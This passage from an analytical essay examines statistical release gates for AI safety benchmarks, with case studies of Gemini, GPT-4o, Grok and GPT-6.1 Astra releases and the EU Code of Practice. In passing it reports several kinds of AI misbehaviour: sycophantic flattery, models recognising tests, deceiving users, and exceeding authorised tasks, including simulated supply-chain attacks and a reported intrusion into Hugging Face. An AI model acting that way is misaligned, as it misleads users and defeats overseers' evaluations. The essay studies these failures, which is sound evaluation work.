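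A cumulative decline budget limits the total loss over several releases, say to 3 points over six. The developer can enforce it by giving each release a 0.5-point margin, but a non-inferiority gate would then need about 17,300 prompts per release at 7% discordance. Comparing each candidate with the anchor measures the total decline directly, so the gate can use the full 3-point margin and would need about 1,030 prompts, even if 15% were discordant. Adding up the measured declines from each release would be too imprecise because their errors accumulate. After five releases tested on fresh prompts, the standard error of the sum would be about 4.2 points.

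Expiry dates force someone to check a baseline that would otherwise go unchecked. A gate could reject any baseline more than three months old or recorded before a change to the prompts or grader. At expiry, the developer should rerun the *same* anchor version under current conditions. Replacing it with the current incumbent would turn the anchor into a slow rolling baseline. The developer should renew the baseline early, because a rerun could delay an urgent fix that arrives just after expiry.

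Feng and colleagues suggest a version of this for medical software, in which experts do a full analysis every couple of years and an automated policy approves updates in between. The full analysis would be a good time to decide whether the anchor still makes sense. An old version may have scored 99% because it also refused half of all harmless questions, and no useful model should have to match that score.

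The anchor should also rise when safety clearly improves, or it will become an outdated, low baseline. To avoid raising it after a lucky result, the developer can require a fresh run whose lower confidence bound is above the anchor's score. On 200 prompts, a true 1-point gain would pass that test only about 13% of the time. Small gains can still add up to a higher anchor if the developer compares each release with the anchor instead of the previous release.

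Feng and colleagues tested a similar rule in a policy called BABR, which gives a manufacturer more room for error after each proven improvement. When models improved slowly, BABR often detected at most one improvement in a window and behaved much like BAC.

For most developers, it is probably best to run the candidate, the incumbent and the best confirmed earlier version together before each major release. On a 200-prompt benchmark, this means grading 600 responses instead of 200, which takes little extra work if the grading is mostly automatic. Keeping the old version available is harder. A developer who builds on another company's hosted model may lose access when the provider retires it, and can prepare only by running the old and new models together before that date.

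### What release histories could settle

This recommendation is based on arithmetic, simulations and experience in other fields. Researchers could measure how well each remedy works from a record of real releases, but the record would have to include blocked candidates too. The developer would need to keep every version usable and test them all on the same few thousand prompts, with one grader, to get a good estimate of each version's true safety. Researchers could then rerun the small, noisy gate under each baseline policy, count the false blocks and false releases, and measure the total decline.

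The most useful quantity to measure would be the average true change from one candidate to the next. If it is clearly positive, a rolling baseline does little harm and an anchor mostly causes delay, but if it is slightly negative, the anchor is essential. If true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about 100 releases to distinguish an average loss of 0.5 points per release from no change. A developer of large models may not produce that many in a decade, but Maiorano's marketing assistant, with more than 20 releases in four weeks, would reach 100 in about five months.

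xAI's published cards could not answer the question, because the prompts, the grading and the system prompt all changed between releases. Nor would a replay show how developers react to a policy. A team that knows it has 3 points to spend at every release may spend them, and a team that has to match its best earlier version may train differently. To measure that, a company with many similar products could assign different baseline policies to them at random and compare their safety after a year.

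## Whether a score change should decide the release

Even a precise test against a fresh baseline only measures how two models respond to a set of prompts. People who design release gates disagree about whether that result should decide the release. A binding gate stops the release if the test fails, while an advisory gate passes the result to people who weigh it with other evidence and may release the candidate anyway.

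### The case for a binding gate

By the time of the final test, the developer has paid for the training and may have promised customers a date. Anyone who wants to release the candidate can find reasons to discount a bad result, such as grader mistakes or artificial prompts. These reasons are often true, but few people look for grader errors in a test that the candidate passed, so nearly all the corrections favour release. A rule fixed in advance prevents people from discounting a bad result after they have seen it.

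The harm from overriding the gate depends on how well reviewers can tell good candidates from bad ones. The table shows three ways to respond when the non-inferiority gate from the worked example (200 prompts, 5-point margin) blocks a candidate.

| Response to a failed gate | Equally safe candidate released | Candidate 6 points worse released |
|---|---|---|
| Never override | 85% | 1% |
| Override half of all failures at random | 93% | 51% |
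| Override 80% of failures by equally safe candidates and 10% by worse ones | 97% | 11% |

Random overrides would remove most of the gate's value. Even quite skilled reviewers would let through about ten times as many harmful candidates as the gate alone, although they would almost eliminate false blocks.

A company can also change the rule itself, so a gate it sets for itself is binding only until the company rewrites it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had revised its policy on catastrophic risks and would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Outsiders can at least see a change to a published rule, just as they could see that xAI had released a coding model well over its own limit on dishonesty.

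### The case for an advisory gate

A benchmark score can fall for harmless reasons. The grader may have made more mistakes, or the developer may have intentionally made the model refuse less. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on most tests of harmful output, so an update that removes needless refusals can lower the score and still be an improvement.

Suppose that, in every million requests, 1,000 resemble the prompts in the worked example and 50,000 are harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The candidate's 3-point decline would add 30 unsafe responses. If the same update cut needless refusals from 10% to 4%, it would also add 3,000 useful answers. Most people would probably accept that trade if the 30 responses were mild insults, and reject it if they were workable instructions for a weapon. The safe-response rate cannot settle the question because it counts a mild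 insult and weapon instructions equally.

A binding gate also gives the model team a reason to train on prompts like those in the test, which can raise the score without making the model safer elsewhere. Developers can reduce this by hiding the test prompts from the team, but then they have to limit what they tell the team about each failure.

### Gemini's reported declines

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Google released in April 2025 broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash had. On automated tests, violations rose by 4.1 points for text prompts and 9.6 points for image prompts. By June, when Google made the model generally available, the rises over 2.0 Flash were 8.7 and 12.9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 8.7-point rise, which would exceed the usual 95% margin of error on a test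 of little more than 100 prompts, even if 30% of the prompts had changed verdict between models.

Google said it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely, and that its new models were more willing to answer prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. Staff also reviewed flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The non-egregious losses were concentrated in requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. A separate set of tests, with prompts withheld from the model team, showed "similar safety performance". An internal council made the release decision.

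The explanation is plausible, especially since the model's score for following instructions safely rose by 33.5 points. But it is hard to check because Google published the changes without the underlying rates or the number of prompts. An 8.7-point rise could mean that violations went from 1% to 9.7%, or from 30% to 38.7%.

A manual review can also mislead if it covers only the new model. In the worked example, the grader flagged 18 of the candidate's responses and 12 of the incumbent's. If reviewers checked only the candidate's and overturned a third of the flags, both versions would have 12 and the decline would disappear. If they checked both and overturned a third of each version's flags, the counts would be 12 and 8, and the candidate would still have 50% more unsafe responses. Google does not report whether its reviewers checked 2.0 Flash's responses in the same way.

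Google DeepMind's model cards still used this format in August 2026. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) each compare the new model with the previous one.

| Model | Compared with | Change in text violations, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 |
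| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 |

The changes add up to a rise of about 1.5 points since 2.0 Flash, but that total means little because Google revises its tests and warns that results from different cards are not comparable. So an outsider cannot tell whether 3.7 Flash is safer than 2.0 Flash. Google could find out by running both models on the current test.

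Gemini 3 Flash's unjustified refusals fell by 10.4 points while its text violations also fell, which shows that a model can refuse less without becoming less safe. Both rose slightly with 3.7 Flash, so a tradeoff between them does not explain the extra violations. Google DeepMind wrote that 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to 3.6 Flash, and the difference may be due to chance. At the worked example's 7% discordance, a 1.17-point rise would exceed the 95% allowance only if the test had more than about 1,400 prompts.

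Google's wording has not always matched the precision of its tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) states that the model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro across safety and tone. Violations rose by 0.10 and 0.11 points on two of the three safety tests and fell by 0.33 on the third. If the two models' results differed on 7% of prompts, distinguishing a change of 0.1 points from chance would take about 190,000 prompts.

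Google's models must meet fixed launch thresholds for child safety, although the model cards do not give the values. For other content, Google reports relative scores and reviews the losses by hand. Google's responsibility update (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. It is reasonable to set fixed limits for the gravest harms and use judgement for the rest, but outsiders have to trust Google's judgement.

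### The sycophancy update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release the update.

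OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. It chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

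The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a new reward in training. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and adjustments to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

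After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous model version, which took about a day.

None of the three release rules would have stopped this update, because OpenAI had no test that scored sycophancy. Adding thousands of prompts to its existing tests would not have helped. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models and give direct feedback before launch.

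In this episode, the test results were favourable, but the people with doubts were right. This is good evidence that people should be able to block a candidate that passed its tests, though it does not support letting them release one that failed.

### Saturated tests and models that recognise them

A test can also become too easy to be informative. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both complied with 0.00% of the requests in its child-safety test. These scores cannot rule out a small difference between the models, even on similar requests. A saturated test can still catch a serious fault, but it cannot show that a new model is weaker against attacks it doesn't include.

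Newer models may also score better because they can tell they are being tested. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there. Google was assessing the model's capacity for stealth, so the finding does not show that the model behaves differently on content-safety prompts.

If a model did behave better when it recognised a test, the effect on a regression-based gate could be large. Suppose both versions respond safely 98% of the time when they recognise a test. When they do not, the incumbent is safe 94% of the time and the candidate 90%. If the incumbent recognises 20% of the prompts and the candidate 80%, their measured scores are

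$$0.2 \times 98 + 0.8 \times 94 = 94.8\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 98 + 0.2 \times 90 = 96.4\%.$$

The candidate would appear 1.6 points safer on the benchmark but be 4 points less safe in ordinary use. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The developer would need prompts that the model cannot distinguish from real requests, perhaps taken from past conversations with the users' permission.

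### Grok 4.6: mixed results and a release

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 after some safety measures had improved and others had worsened. The last column below gives the approximate number of prompts at which each change would exceed a one-sided 95% allowance for chance, without pairing. (The figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor at such low rates.)

| Measure, lower is better | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Prompts needed |
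|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% | 440 |
| Harmful requests in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% | 19,000 |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% | 250 |
| Self-harm and crisis prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% | 3,100 |
| Dishonesty, regraded MASK test | 0.67% | 1.90% | 450 |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% | 15,000 |

SpaceXAI concluded that the model "generally refuses more reliably" than Grok 4.5. It gave no sample sizes or intervals for these results and did not explain the rises. The improvement on standard jailbreaks is probably real, since a rate of 0.04% is possible only with more than 2,000 graded responses. The small improvement on harmful requests could easily be due to chance.

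The jailbreak and StrongREJECT results also show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of test. Both tests measure whether a model gives help that it should refuse, yet compliance nearly vanished on the jailbreak test and more than doubled on StrongREJECT. A gate that used only the jailbreak test would have passed the model, while one that used only StrongREJECT and blocked any detected regression would have held it back if the test had at least about 250 prompts.

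A developer could defend releasing Grok 4.6 by arguing that the attacks in the first test are more common or more harmful than the requests in StrongREJECT. SpaceXAI did not make that argument publicly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. The model had improved on "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between this and the other two behaviours. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could carry on without asking permission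 and use outside tools even when doing so might be unsafe.

OpenAI has not made clear whether it applied an absolute or a relative standard. Jain's statement suggests a fixed standard, and OpenAI had earlier written about strengthening its alignment "thresholds" after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors, which is a relative finding. The model may have failed both kinds of test, or people may have weighed all the evidence without a numerical rule.

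OpenAI's earlier release of GPT-6 Astra makes it less likely that the company applies a simple relative rule. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it anyway. The institute had tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that it might have acted differently because it recognised the simulation, so releasing it was not necessarily inconsistent.

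The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch after poor safety results. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot predict when it will do so again.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

European rules already attach legal consequences to this kind of comparison. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", and it reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer applies this test separately to each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control.

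The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes is true if the model is the developer's own. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

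The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the risk could arise. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must *all* be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". There must also be no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that is reasonably likely to increase the risk materially.

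Lower scores are better here because the Code's comparison is meant for dangerous capabilities. Developers may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. On a refusal benchmark, where a higher score is safer, the developer would have to reverse the comparison. A fall in refusals could also count as a known difference in safeguards under the third condition.

Independent outside experts do not need to evaluate a qualifying model for that risk. Its developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or complete the work it skipped.

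The Code does not define a "negligible margin of error". It gives no confidence level, sample size or number of benchmarks, and these choices strongly affect whether a model passes. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks. If the Code allowed no margin, the new model would have to score no higher than the old one on every benchmark, which would happen about 0.1% of the time. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors on each benchmark, it would pass about 60% of the time.

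That allowance would work like a detected-drop rule, so a smaller and noisier benchmark would make the exemption easier to obtain. But the Code also tells developers to account for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests a non-inferiority rule, under which uncertainty counts against the new model. That seems the better reading because the exemption removes an outside check. However, the Code does not define this margin either, so a developer and the AI Office could both follow the text and reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

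Google used similar reasoning in July 2026, when it skipped the full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash because it judged that the model had no meaningful new capabilities in those areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did run extra cybersecurity tests. A month later, it tested 3.7 Flash directly and found that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. This shows how quickly a reference model can become outdated, though it does not mean that 3.6 Flash would also have reached that level.

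### What a defensible override records

People who overrule a gate should leave a record that someone else can check. The EU's Code requires developers to review, at least once a year, any departures from their own safety framework and the reasons for them, but a record for a single release needs more detail.

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The rule, the verdict and the confidence bounds before any review | Keeps the original result visible |
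| The reason for the override and the evidence for it | Lets others test the claim |
| The likely harm if the reason is wrong | Shows what the developer is risking |
| The name of the person who decided, preferably outside the product team | Makes someone accountable and reduces commercial pressure |
| An end date and a result that would trigger a return to the incumbent | Stops the exception from becoming permanent |

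Suppose the developer in the worked example believes that grader errors caused the failure. It could ask two people to relabel the responses to all 14 changed prompts without knowing which version wrote them. If four of the ten breaks turned out to be grader errors and all four fixes were genuine, the measured decline would shrink from 3 points to 1. The lower confidence bound would move from −6.1 points to −3.6, inside the 5-point margin. The relabelers should also check a sample of the 178 prompts that both versions passed, because the grader may have missed unsafe responses there. These checks would be a much better basis for release than a general remark that the losses were not serious.

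### Whether gates predict harm after release

A developer can check whether its gate is useful by comparing score changes with changes in how the model responds to real requests. With users' permission, it could run both versions on a random sample of these requests and have people judge the responses. It should include candidates that the gate blocked, without showing their responses to users. Otherwise a gate that stopped every harmful model could look useless, because all the released models would be about equally safe.

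Harm is much rarer in ordinary use than on a benchmark, so detecting an increase in it takes a lot of data. If the incumbent responds unsafely to one request in 1,000, detecting a 50% increase with 80% power takes about 62,000 requests per version without pairing. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of safe responses would produce about 30 false alarms for every real failure, and people would have to check nearly 1,900 flagged responses per version.

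Stored requests would reveal little about harms that build up as a user reacts to the model, such as the effects of flattery. To detect these harms, the developer would need complaints, incident reports and closely monitored trials with a small share of users. The developer could also compare releases that passed the gate with releases that needed an override. If the overridden releases caused clearly more harm, the reviewers were overruling the gate too readily.

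The developer could then calculate the correlation between the change in benchmark score and the change in harm. With 20 candidates, the correlation would have to be about 0.44 or stronger to be statistically significant. Noise limits its strength. If true changes in safety have a standard deviation of 2 points, a 200-prompt benchmark with a standard error of 1.9 points could show a correlation of at most about 0.73, even if it measured exactly the right thing. With 2,000 prompts, the limit would be about 0.96, so a correlation that was still weak would suggest that the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing.
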